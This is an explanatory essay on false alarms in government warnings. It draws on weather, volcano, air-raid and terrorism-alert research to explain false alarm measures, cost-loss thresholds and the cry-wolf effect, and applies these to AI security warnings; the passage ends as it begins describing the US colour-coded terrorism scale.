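# False alarms and the credibility of government AI security warnings

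## What a false alarm is and how many to expect

Governments now warn about artificial intelligence and sometimes act on their warnings. In June 2026 the United States ordered that access to two models from the AI company Anthropic be cut off, and it lifted the order 18 days later. People deciding whether to heed the next warning will look at how the earlier ones turned out. To judge that record fairly, they need to know how many false alarms even a competent warner would produce, which is usually more than people expect.

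A warning is a public or official statement that a harmful event is possible or likely, meant to make someone take precautions. A false alarm is a warning after which the event does not happen. Weather services, volcano observatories, health agencies and intelligence services all issue warnings under uncertainty, and all produce false alarms. Meteorologists have kept the most careful records, because they can check whether a storm arrived within the stated hours. Most of the terms and calculations used for false alarms come from them.

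### Four outcomes and two measures

On any one occasion (a day, a storm, a week) a warner either warns or does not, and the event either happens or does not. That makes four possible outcomes. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, attaches to each one an expense and a frequency, for a user who takes a precaution whenever there is a warning:

| Outcome | Warning? | Event? | What the user pays | How often it occurs |
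|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Yes | Yes | C, the cost of the precaution | s × H |
| False alarm | Yes | No | C | (1 − s) × F |
| Miss | No | Yes | L, the loss from the event | s × (1 − H) |
| All clear | No | No | Nothing | (1 − s) × (1 − F) |

Here s is the base rate, how often the event happens with or without a warning. H is the hit rate, the share of events that a warning preceded. F is the false alarm rate, the share of occasions without the event on which the warner still issued a warning.

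People often confuse the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that the event did not follow, with the false alarm rate, which is the share of days without the event that had a warning. Suppose a warner issues storm warnings on 10 days out of 100, and storms occur on 4 of those 10. Of the other 90 days, 2 have storms and 88 do not. The false alarm ratio is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false alarm rate is 6 out of the 94 days without storms, or about 6%. A critic could accurately quote the first figure and a spokesman the second.

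Specialists also confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrects an earlier paper in which the same authors wrote "rate" where they meant "ratio". It also reviews 26 articles that used the terms in American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007, 10 of which departed from the accepted definitions.

The false alarm ratio reflects what an audience experiences, since people notice warnings but not quiet days. The false alarm rate describes the quality of the detector, and computing it requires counting the occasions with neither a warning nor an event. That is easy for daily weather, but AI has no agreed unit to count, because a government might have warned about any model in any week. The ratio is therefore usually the only figure available for AI warnings, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which the warner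 does not control.

### Why warnings of rare events are mostly false

Suppose an event happens in 1 week in 1,000. A system catches 90% of the events and raises an alarm in only 1% of the quiet weeks, which sounds like a very good system. Over 100,000 weeks (1,000 sites watched for 100 weeks each, say) the outcomes are:

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
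| No warning | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 warnings, about 8%, come before an event, so the false alarm ratio is 92% although the false alarm rate is 1%. The ratio is high because events are rare, not because the detector is faulty. There are 999 quiet weeks for every eventful one, so false alarms in 1% of the quiet weeks far outnumber correct warnings in 90% of the eventful ones. If the event happened in 1 week in 10, the same system's false alarm ratio would be about 9%.

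Improving the hit rate hardly helps. If the system caught every event, the share of warnings that are true would rise from 8% to 9%. For half the warnings to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% of quiet weeks to about 0.09%, an elevenfold reduction.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide here. The system classifies 99% of weeks correctly, but one that never issued a warning would classify 99.9% correctly and miss every event.

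The example also shows that a short record proves little. A good warner with a false alarm ratio of 92% has about an even chance of starting with eight false alarms. A useless warner, who picks weeks at random, would do so about 99% of the time, which is only about twice as often. Somebody who starts out fairly confident in a warning agency should therefore be only a little less confident after eight false alarms. But this doesn't show that the agency is competent, because an incompetent one would also produce a long run of false alarms, and either could excuse every failure by saying that the event is rare.

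### When a false alarm is worth its price

Whether a 92% false alarm ratio is tolerable depends on what a precaution costs and what it saves. The standard way to work this out, which goes back to papers by the meteorologist A. H. Murphy in 1966 and 1977, compares two expected bills. Someone who takes the precaution pays C for certain. Someone who does not pays L if the event happens, so with probability p the expected bill is p × L. Taking the precaution is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, which is to say when

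p > C / L.

The ratio on the right is the cost-loss threshold. If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above 2%. Warnings issued at exactly 2% will be false 49 times out of 50, and someone who heeds every one will still break even.

In the rare-event example above, each warning has an 8% chance of being correct, well over the 2% threshold for a user whose precaution costs 1 and whose loss would be 50. Acting on all 1,089 warnings costs that user 1,089 and prevents 90 losses, worth 4,500. For a user whose precaution costs a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 10%, so the same warnings fall short of it, and acting on them costs 1,089 to save 900. It is reasonable for the first user to act on the warnings and the second to ignore them, despite the identical false alarm ratio, because their stakes differ.

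This calculation makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles, from 2% to 4% in the example, so a government that wants people to act on low probabilities needs effective precautions. The second is that users do what the calculation recommends. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (2004) modifies the calculation so that a forecast's value depends on how many users comply, and hence on how many false alarms they have seen. In Roulston and Smith's reading of the fable, the villagers stopped responding when about 67% of alarms were false, although a cost-benefit analysis might have justified tolerating as many as 90%. A false alarm can therefore cost more than C, because it may also reduce the response to the next warning. The evidence on how large this extra cost is in practice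 is mixed.

### Trading misses against false alarms

People who issue warnings usually have evidence of varying strength, and they choose how much of it to require before they warn. Signal detection theory is the usual model of that choice. *Lives Saved versus Time Lost* (Ugarov 2023) applies it to American tornado warnings. The model reduces the evidence about each storm to a single score. The scores of storms that produce a tornado and storms that do not form two overlapping bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Ugarov sets the peak for tornado-producing storms 1.35 higher, which is near the upper end of estimates of forecasters' actual skill. In the model, one storm in ten produces a tornado, and the forecaster warns about every storm that scores above a chosen cut-off.

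The first three rows below show that model's results at different cut-offs. The last row shows a hypothetical detector that separates the two groups twice as well.

| Distance between the peaks | Warn when the probability is above | Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 10% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 1.35 | 20% | 53% | 10% | 63% |
| 1.35 | 50% | 17% | 1% | 36% |
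| 2.70 | 20% | 85% | 5% | 34% |

With a fixed detector, reducing false alarms also reduces hits. A weather service criticized for its false alarms could halve its false alarm ratio by raising its cut-off from 10% to 50%, but it would then miss 83% of tornadoes instead of 25%. Only a better detector can reduce both false alarms and misses. A falling false alarm ratio alone therefore doesn't show whether the warner has improved its detection or is just issuing fewer warnings.

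(The false alarm ratio in the second row is 63% and not 80%, even though the cut-off is a probability of 20%. Most warnings sit somewhere above the cut-off, and only the borderline ones are false 80% of the time.)

In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) tried to work out where to set the cut-off for an alarm at five volcanoes. Their model uses seismic data to score the likelihood of an eruption within 48 hours. They replayed old records to see what would have happened if officials had closed the area every time the score passed a cut-off. At Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the model would have produced 40 false alarms and one correct alarm, and still cut losses by about 90%, because closing hiking trails is cheap. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where 22 people died in 2019, it would have cut losses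 by 36%.

These are favourable conditions. The calculation assumes that officials act on every alarm and that evacuation removes all risk to life, and the Ontake result rests on a single eruption. Still, two findings seem likely to apply to other rare disasters. First, setting the cut-off too high destroyed most of the value, because the losses from a handful of missed eruptions outweighed years of small savings. Second, the benefit took a long time to appear. By the end of the record at Ruapehu, another New Zealand volcano, heeding the forecasts had cost more in total than ignoring them, because no disaster had happened to occur. Anyone reviewing the warnings then would have judged them a waste of money.

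The cost-loss sum also treats a hundred small expenses as equal to one large one, which is not how most people or governments see a catastrophe. Stephenson works through a hazard that strikes on 1 day in 30, with a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. The cut-off that minimises the average bill gives a false alarm rate of 8%, while the one that best limits the bill in an exceptionally bad month gives 23%. On Stephenson's assumptions about the detector, moving from the first cut-off to the second raises the number of warnings from about three a month to about seven, and the share of events caught from roughly half to three quarters. The more cautious setting saves almost nothing on average compared with never acting, but it makes ruinous months rarer, much as an insurance policy does.

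The gap widens as events get rarer. For extremely rare events, detectors also tend to lose their skill, and Stephenson shows that warnings then do more good than harm on average only if the warner issues far fewer warnings than there are events. A warner who cares about the worst losses can reasonably issue about as many warnings as there are events. Much of the disagreement over warnings of AI catastrophe may come from this difference in goals. Someone who wants to minimize average losses will want almost no warnings, while someone trying to avoid the worst case will accept many more false alarms, even if they agree about every probability.

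Which detector is best can depend on how much protection costs. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with penalties for compounding losses and for the decline in trust after repeated false alarms. In some southern European cities, the physics-based system, which catches more events, was the better choice where protection was cheap. The AI system, which raises fewer false alarms, was better where protection cost more.

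### Cases that look like false alarms

Using the four outcomes requires assuming that someone can tell whether the event happened and that the warning did not affect it. These assumptions are doubtful in several common cases.

A near miss is an event that happens but spares the people who were warned, or arrives weaker or later than the warning said. The average US tornado warning covers about 275 square miles, and by the figures Ugarov uses, the average tornado strikes about 0.3 of a square mile. So when a tornado follows a warning, it misses roughly 899 of every 900 places in the warned area. The warning counts as correct, but it felt like a false alarm to nearly everyone who took shelter. Official false alarm ratios (about 70% for US tornado warnings) therefore understate how often warnings seem false to the people who receive them.

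A technical error is a warning that nobody meant to issue, such as a drill message that an operator sends out live or an alert from a broken sensor. Technical errors should be counted separately because they show problems with equipment and procedures, not how well the warner judges danger. Changing the cut-off for issuing warnings would not prevent them.

An averted event is one that would have happened without the warning. Sirens do not change a tornado's path, so meteorologists can mostly ignore averted events when they count tornadoes, though not when they count casualties. Averted events matter much more when the danger comes from people. If a government warns that criminals can misuse an AI model and the developer fixes the weakness, the misuse never occurs and the warning is counted as a false alarm. Successful precautions make the warning that prompted them look mistaken, which is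 called the prevention paradox. The four-outcome table has no cell for averted events, and to fill one in, a reviewer would need to estimate what would have happened without the warning.

A warning is unverified if the audience cannot yet tell whether it was true. The evidence may be secret, or the warner may have given no date by which the event should occur. Such a warning is neither a false alarm nor a hit, but people who keep a tally tend to count it as one or the other. Suppose a government has issued ten warnings, of which two came true, three proved false and five remain unverified. Its false alarm ratio could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on how the last five turn out, so anyone who quotes a single figure is making an assumption about those five.

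A warning can be a false alarm without being a mistake. Assuming otherwise is probably the most common confusion about false alarms. If a warner correctly puts the chance of disaster at 5%, no disaster will follow 19 times out of 20. We can only tell whether the warner's probability was wrong by looking at many such warnings together.

### What a probability adds to a yes-or-no warning

A yes-or-no warning applies one probability cut-off, chosen by the warner, to everyone. If users have different cost-loss thresholds, that cut-off will be wrong for many of them. The warner could instead publish the probability and let users apply their own cut-offs.

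In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) use a 1953 theorem by David Blackwell to prove that, under certain conditions, people can do at least as well with a probability as with a yes-or-no message. Anyone who knows the probability can work out which message it would have produced and act on that, and they can often do better. The paper's example is a 30% chance that the monsoon rains will start and then stop. A farmer who would be ruined by a failed crop may want to wait, while a farmer with a secure outside income may want to plant. The message "The rains are not expected yet" would suit only the first farmer. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent probabilistic forecasts along these lines to 38 million farmers every week.

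The conditions are that the probabilities match how often the event occurs and that people understand them. The first condition was hard to meet because the raw output of one AI weather model was overconfident. The researchers had to combine AI forecasts with a statistical model of past seasons before the probabilities were good enough to send out. The forecasts also had to improve on what farmers already knew. In one region, historical averages alone gave a 9% chance that the rains would start in the week after June 26. If the rains had not started by then, taking that into account raised the chance to 42%.

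Some users get no value from a yes-or-no forecast but would benefit from a probability. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, converted an AI weather model that gives a single forecast into one that gives a spread of 49. For unusually high or low values one day ahead, the single forecast was useful only to users with a cost-loss threshold between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the probabilistic version was useful from 0.01 to 0.89. The user in the earlier example, who pays 1 to avoid losing 50 and so has a threshold of 0.02, would benefit only from the probabilistic version.

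That is uncomfortable for governments, because the people with very low thresholds stand to lose the most and have the easiest precautions to take. A warning lets people apply their own thresholds, but an order that restricts everyone's access to a product imposes one threshold on all of them, including those for whom the restriction is burdensome and the danger remote. Such an order can be justified when the harm falls on third parties, who cannot protect themselves through their own choices.

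Ugarov surveyed households about what they would do at different stated probabilities of a tornado, and estimated that probabilistic warnings would be worth $76–139 million a year more than the current yes-or-no warnings, which are worth $96–140 million. They would also save about seven lives a year on top of the 19 that current warnings save. Much of the gain comes from warning at lower probabilities. A standard tornado warning implies a roughly 35% chance of a tornado within ten miles, but 60% of people in the mail survey said they would take some action at 20%. Probabilistic warnings would therefore produce more warnings that no tornado follows, and people would still be better off.

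*Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard and colleagues, 2021) gives a far larger figure for businesses, $1.3–5.6 billion a year in the Dallas area alone. Ugarov objects that this assumes forecasters would issue each level of probability equally often. Tornadoes are rare and hard to predict, so in the signal detection model only 2.5% of forecasts go above 50%. Howard's estimate therefore assumes far more confident forecasts than real forecasters can make. That objection seems right, and the lower estimate is safer to use. However, the lower estimate relies on what people say they would do, and it counts the roughly one third who would only look for more information as people who will take shelter in time.

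Experimental results are more mixed. *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024) compared five probabilistic formats with the current warning, which is a shape on a map. Participants who saw probabilities understood the risk better and trusted the forecast more. When the researchers drew the edge of the warned area at a 10% chance, these participants made fewer correct sheltering decisions at low probabilities and more at high ones, with no overall improvement. When the edge was at about 30%, their decisions were better overall. Ugarov's model finds much of its benefit at low probabilities, so that part of the estimate is the least secure. Most warnings of rare disasters also have to be issued at low probabilities.

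## How repeated false alarms change what people do

Anyone who warns about rare disasters even when the probability is low will raise many false alarms, and people may eventually stop responding. In this cry-wolf effect, earlier false alarms make people believe the warner less or comply less with the next warning. Researchers have looked for the effect in laboratory experiments, surveys, tornado death records and the movements of mobile phones. Some found a large effect and others found none, though forecasters and emergency managers tend to take it for granted.

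### Three routes to inaction

False alarms can lead to inaction in three ways. People may believe warnings less because they think the warner is often wrong. They may become habituated, having heard the siren so often that it no longer gets their attention. Or they may grow weary, so that even if they hear and believe the warning, they can't face another night in the cellar or another day's lost pay.

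Disbelief, habituation and weariness respond to different remedies. A true alarm should restore belief, but it does not reduce habituation and may add to it, since a siren is just as loud and repetitive when the danger is real. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (2025), a study of Chile's emergency messages, raises the possibility that habituation occurs even within a single emergency, because the first alert surprises people but they may find the follow-ups repetitive. A warner can counter habituation by changing the signal or using it less, and weariness by asking for easier or shorter precautions. Weary people are also likely to give up demanding precautions first and keep the easy ones, whereas people who have stopped believing the warnings have little reason to keep either.

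### How far belief should fall

Some loss of belief is reasonable, and it is possible to work out how much. Suppose a hearer thinks that a warner is equally likely to be a good one, whose warnings are right half the time, or a poor one, whose warnings are right a tenth of the time. Three warnings in a row then prove false. A good warner would have such a run with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and a poor one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. By Bayes' rule, the hearer's belief that the warner is good should now be

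0.125 / (0.125 + 0.729) ≈ 15%.

The chance that the next warning is true is 15% × 0.5 plus 85% × 0.1, or about 16%, down from 30% at the start.

| False alarms so far | Belief that the warner is good | Chance that the next warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 24% |
| 2 | 24% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 16% |
| 5 | 5% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 10% |

People should act on a warning when the chance that it is true exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. Someone whose precaution costs a fiftieth of the loss should keep responding after any number of false alarms, because the chance of a true warning never falls below 10%, but someone whose precaution costs a fifth should stop after two. Compliance across a town can therefore fall without anyone making a mistake, and the first to stop responding will be those with the least at stake or the most expensive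 precautions.

A correct warning is five times as likely to come from the good warner as from the poor one, so after three false alarms, a single correct warning raises the belief that the warner is good from 15% back to 46%.

The model assumes that people who hear warnings learn whether each one came true, count the outcomes correctly and never suspect that the warner is always wrong. Most of the research is on people who do not meet these conditions.

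### What laboratory experiments show

The modern research began with the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* (1984) describes experiments in which volunteers expected an electric shock that the experimenter then called off. When the threat returned, the volunteers showed weaker physical signs of fear. The experiments measured fear, not whether people take precautions, and people can take shelter without being very frightened.

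*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites later experiments by the psychologist James Bliss, which found that people respond to alarms in proportion to how likely they think the danger is. This is a poor rule for rare disasters. If one alarm in ten is real and the cost-loss threshold is 2%, the right policy is to respond to all ten, and someone who responds to only one in ten will probably ignore the real one.

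The experiment behind *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) is the most informative one for warnings, and LeClerc (2014) describes it in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. Students at the University of Washington decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile on average when the probability of freezing was above 20%. A computer aid advised most of the students, and LeClerc varied the probability of freezing at which it recommended salting. After he removed outliers, 354 participants remained.

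The trust scores in the table run from 1 to 6. A compliance score of 1.00 means that people given the advice chose just as a comparison group without it did.

| Aid advises salt at | Times advised | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed, of 18 | Trust | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
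| 40% or more | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The top of the table shows a cry-wolf effect. The aid with the most false alarms earned the least trust, and people followed it less than the two aids below it. But the aid with the fewest false alarms had the highest trust score and the lowest compliance of all. LeClerc suggests that compliance was low because this aid failed to recommend salt before 11 of the 18 freezes. The students apparently liked an aid that seldom bothered them but ignored its recommendations, which a survey measuring only trust would not detect.

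Some of the students also saw the probability of freezing next to the advice. They made better decisions, trusted the forecasts a little more and complied more. Among those whose aid used the 20% cut-off, compliance was 1.20 with the probability and 1.11 without it. Lowering the false alarm ratio from 64% to 60% made no reliable difference. LeClerc concludes that adding probabilities works better than reducing false alarms, though a cut of four percentage points was a weak test. The experiment covered false alarm ratios from 53% to 68%, and the students saw 18 freezes, so it provides little evidence about warnings that are wrong 95% of the time and concern something nobody has seen.

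People also need to find out whether warnings were right before a good warner can earn their trust. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students in Tel Aviv sort faulty products from sound ones with the help of an alarm. Some students had an alarm that was right 90% of the time, which was better than they could do alone, but they relied on it too little. Telling them after every decision whether they had been right raised both their trust and their performance. The same feedback did not stop other students from relying on an alarm that was worse than their own judgment.

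### Hurricanes and tornadoes

For years, most field studies of real storms reported no cry-wolf effect. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) describes a well-known example, a study by the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and then Fran, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. Within two weeks of Fran, the researchers interviewed 271 people outside shops in Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach. Of these, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and 76% had done the same thing both times. About a fifth said they would not leave for another hurricane. Most of that group thought their homes were safe, and only a few blamed earlier false alarms.

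This evidence is weaker than it looks. Fran was the stronger storm, which could have hidden a drop in people's willingness to evacuate, and one unnecessary evacuation is not a long series of false alarms. There was also a sign that residents were tired of the trouble of evacuating. Only one road leads off Hilton Head, and it jammed during Bertha. Some residents decided to wait, and by the time the road cleared, the forecast had moved north and they never left.

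Dow also found that people had a low opinion of the officials who had ordered them to evacuate. When asked for their most reliable source of information, 15–18% named the Weather Channel and 6–8% the governor's office. Dow concluded that officials had lost credibility even though evacuation had held up, because residents were judging the storm for themselves. Without a survey from before the storms, it's hard to say how much of that loss the false alarms caused.

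*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher, with other factors held constant. Simmons and Sutter calculate that the fall in the national false alarm ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4–11%. They also found that longer warning times and fewer false alarms save about equally many lives, so the National Weather Service could not expect to gain by trading one for the other. Anyone choosing a cut-off for warnings therefore needs to consider that each extra false alarm makes later warnings less effective.

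*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) used a large regional survey to examine why people might not take shelter, which death counts don't show. People who thought their local tornado warnings were inaccurate, because of either false alarms or missed tornadoes, trusted the National Weather Service less. Those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter in a hypothetical warning. The researchers also matched answers to the warning archives and found that these perceptions partly reflected each area's actual record. The results fit the belief model's prediction that errors lower trust and lower trust reduces response, though the evidence for the last step is what people said they would do.

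For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households within about a month of each of 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked whether anyone had taken protective action. They compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over three years. They estimated that a ratio 10 points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

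The same people seemed unaware of how many false alarms they had received. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms on a scale from 1 to 10, about 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of tornado warnings were false in most of the areas. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict these ratings, and the ratings did not predict whether people took action.

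Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016 and found no cry-wolf effect. Respondents lived in counties where about 87% of tornado warnings had been false over five years, but their average estimate was 39%. Neither the true ratio nor the number of warnings their county had received predicted whether they reported taking action. People who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to report acting, which is the reverse of what the belief model predicts.

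Among the respondents, a false alarm raised embarrassment by only 0.12 points on a five-point scale, while relief rose by 1.63 and anger did not change. Breznitz had suggested that people who respond to a false alarm feel foolish and lose face, as PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) recounts. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, though 44% would be more critical of them and 55% would look for more information before acting. That last answer matters for tornadoes, because people often have only minutes to check.

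### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from comparing deaths with survey answers. Small changes in behaviour can produce large changes in deaths. Suppose 60% of people shelter, and those who don't are ten times as likely to die. If sheltering fell to 54%, deaths would rise by about 12%, and if it fell to 45%, they would rise by about 29%. With these invented figures, a drop of 6 to 15 points could produce Simmons and Sutter's whole range. A comparison between two halves of an 800-person survey has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it could easily miss the smaller drop. Surveys also reach only people who survived and were willing to talk. Trainor and colleagues had a response rate of 11%, and 31% of their respondents were over 65.

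Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,000 people, which should be enough to detect a moderate effect, so their null result needs an explanation other than sample size. The counties may have been too similar. About 30% of respondents lived where every tornado warning had been false, and most of the rest lived where the false alarm ratio was not much lower. If most of the cry-wolf effect occurs as the ratio rises from, say, 50% to 80%, little of it would be visible among people already at 87%. Respondents were also recalling a past tornado alert, without the one-month limit that Trainor and colleagues had set.

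The difference between true and perceived false alarm ratios is harder to explain, and it is a problem for any theory that assumes people count false alarms. The National Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning was false, or why. People also mean different things by the term. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, while 35% described a warning without good cause, in some cases a lie. Another 7% thought of a faulty siren or a test. Respondents who trusted their local weather provider also reported fewer false alarms. People's ratings of how often false alarms occur may therefore reflect their opinion of the forecaster as much as their experience. In Ripberger and colleagues' survey, trust could be shaping perceived errors as well as being shaped by them, and we can't determine which came first from a survey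 taken at one time.

The true ratio is calculated for a place, and places differ in many other ways. The south-eastern states have many brief, weak tornadoes that are hard to forecast, and many mobile homes that offer little protection. A region like that could have more false alarms and more deaths without either causing the other. Simmons and Sutter got similar results whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio, which makes a statistical fluke unlikely but does not rule out a lasting regional difference. Trainor and colleagues' 804 interviews cover only 17 events in 17 counties, so any other difference between those counties could look like an effect of false alarms. They urge caution about the result.

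Finally, several of the findings concern intentions, and people who say they would listen more carefully after a false alarm may not do so. The students in the road-salting experiment made actual choices, but with play money.

Repeated false alarms probably reduce protective action by a moderate amount, and people are probably bad at recognizing this effect in themselves. Other factors matter more. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, false alarm ratios and demographic characteristics together explained less than 20% of the variation in whether people acted, and Dow's respondents mostly talked about the strength of the storm and the safety of their house. Forecasters can therefore issue more false alarms than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests, but they cannot ignore the effect on protective action.

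### Air raid alerts and phone location data

Phone location data avoid most of the problems with surveys because they record where millions of people went. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used data from 17 million devices to track how people moved after more than 3,000 air raid alerts from a smartphone app. Variation in the timing of the alerts let them separate the effect of an alert from people's ordinary movements. Civilians reacted sharply at first, but less so as the war went on.

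People responded least to the alerts where they had lived longest under a state of emergency, which suggests habituation or weariness rather than a loss of trust in the warner. The decline in response did not track the quality of the alerts, as it should have if people were simply learning which ones to ignore, and the researchers could not explain it by people finding better ways to shelter. A University of Chicago summary of the work, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, estimates that the public's response to the alerts prevented 35–45% of civilian casualties, and that people could have avoided another 8–15% of the casualties in the later periods if they had kept responding as they did at the start.

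Movement data can't distinguish a person who is too tired to get up from one who has found a better source of warnings. bb.lv's *In Ukraine Mobile Alerts Are Rarely Used* (2026) quotes a Kyiv resident who had switched off the app's notifications and read the warnings on the messaging service Telegram instead. He saw no point in an alert for a few drones 100 kilometres away, and he expected to hear a major attack. In effect, he had set his own cut-off for responding, as the cost-loss calculation recommends, but he could sleep through a serious alert. One man's account doesn't show how common this is.

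Warning fatigue does not always build up with exposure. Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires* summarizes Brenda Mackie's doctoral research on residents of bushfire areas in Australia. Residents who were tired of warnings paid less attention to them, but their fatigue was highest at the beginning of the fire season and fell as the season went on. Perhaps warnings seem more tiresome when no fire is near. If so, people will probably pay less attention to warnings given long before a danger arrives than to those given close to it.

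### Mistakes that officials admit

On January 13, 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a false alert of an incoming ballistic missile during a drill. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. According to research cited by PrepareCenter, people searched for more information and watched what others were doing, some resigned themselves to dying, and some had symptoms of traumatic stress afterwards.

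The Hawaii missile alert was a technical error, and officials publicly said so. People who understand that should trust the warning system's operators less but its radars as much as before. According to PrepareCenter, a single false alarm usually does not reduce the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened. That fits the finding that a third of Trainor and colleagues' respondents think of a false alarm as a warning without good cause, since an explanation gives those people a better account of what happened. But this has not been proven for Hawaii, where the research covers people's distress and what they did that morning. Nobody can know how they would respond to another missile alert until there is one.

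Explaining a false alarm helps less each time the error recurs. In Carnation, Washington, which lies below the Tolt Dam, the sirens that warn of a dam failure have gone off repeatedly when the dam had not failed. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident told the magazine that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew this was probably the wrong decision. Under the belief model, it may well be wrong. The flood would be deadly and the drive is short, so even a small chance of a flood would justify leaving.

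The detector itself can also be wrong. On October 26, 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people, as Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner describe in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*. This was a false alarm in the full sense, because the system misidentified the event. It was also Israel's first public earthquake alert. In the model above, one false alarm at the start lowers belief that the warner is good from 50% to 36%.

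### Warnings about events that have never happened

Almost all of this evidence comes from dangers that people know are real. People in Oklahoma know that tornadoes happen and only have to judge whether one is coming tonight. Some warnings, including many about AI, concern events that have never occurred, and for these the belief model predicts that false alarms do more damage.

In the first version of the model, the hearer was sure that even the poor warner was right a tenth of the time. Now suppose the hearer also considers a third kind of warner, one who is never right because the danger isn't real, and thinks all three equally likely. The chance that a warning is true starts at 20%, then falls to about 7% after three false alarms and under 3% after ten. Someone with a cost-loss threshold of 2% would have kept responding forever in the first version, but now stops after the fourteenth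 false alarm. One correct warning would sharply raise the hearer's belief, because it would show that the danger exists and that the warner can detect it. But if the event has never happened, no warning has been correct, so false alarms can only lower belief, and many hearers will also lower it after warnings that were never verified.

People facing an unfamiliar danger are also less able to judge it for themselves. The residents of South Carolina kept evacuating while they lost faith in officials, because they could follow the storm's track on television and make their own decisions. The man in Kyiv can hear a major attack. When people cannot detect a danger themselves, they have to rely on the warner, and a loss of credibility that made little difference in a hurricane could then matter a great deal. The reassuring surveys about storm warnings are therefore a poor guide to unfamiliar dangers.

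Habituation is probably a smaller problem, since it requires people to hear the same signal repeatedly, and warnings about new dangers are usually few and varied. Weariness depends on who bears the burden of the warnings. A siren takes an hour or a night from each household, while a restriction on a product can cost a few companies a great deal of money, so they have every reason to keep count of false alarms.

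## How vague warnings and suspected motives cost trust: terrorism threat levels

Hardly anyone can judge a terrorist threat without officials' help, because the evidence of a plot is usually secret. People can't follow a terrorist cell on television as the residents of South Carolina followed the hurricanes. From 2002 to 2011 the United States warned of terrorism with a five-colour scale called the Homeland Security Advisory System. Officials raised it above its usual level only eight times in the first five years, so most Americans heard far fewer alerts than people in tornado country do. The scale still lost public confidence, largely because people couldn't tell what an alert meant or whether politics had prompted it.

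### How the colours worked

Tom Ridge, then the White House director of homeland security, announced the scale in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. The levels were green (low risk), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The attorney general chose the level until February 2003, when the job passed to the secretary of homeland security, by then Ridge. The secretary consulted a council of cabinet members and the heads of the FBI and CIA, and if they could not agree, the president decided.

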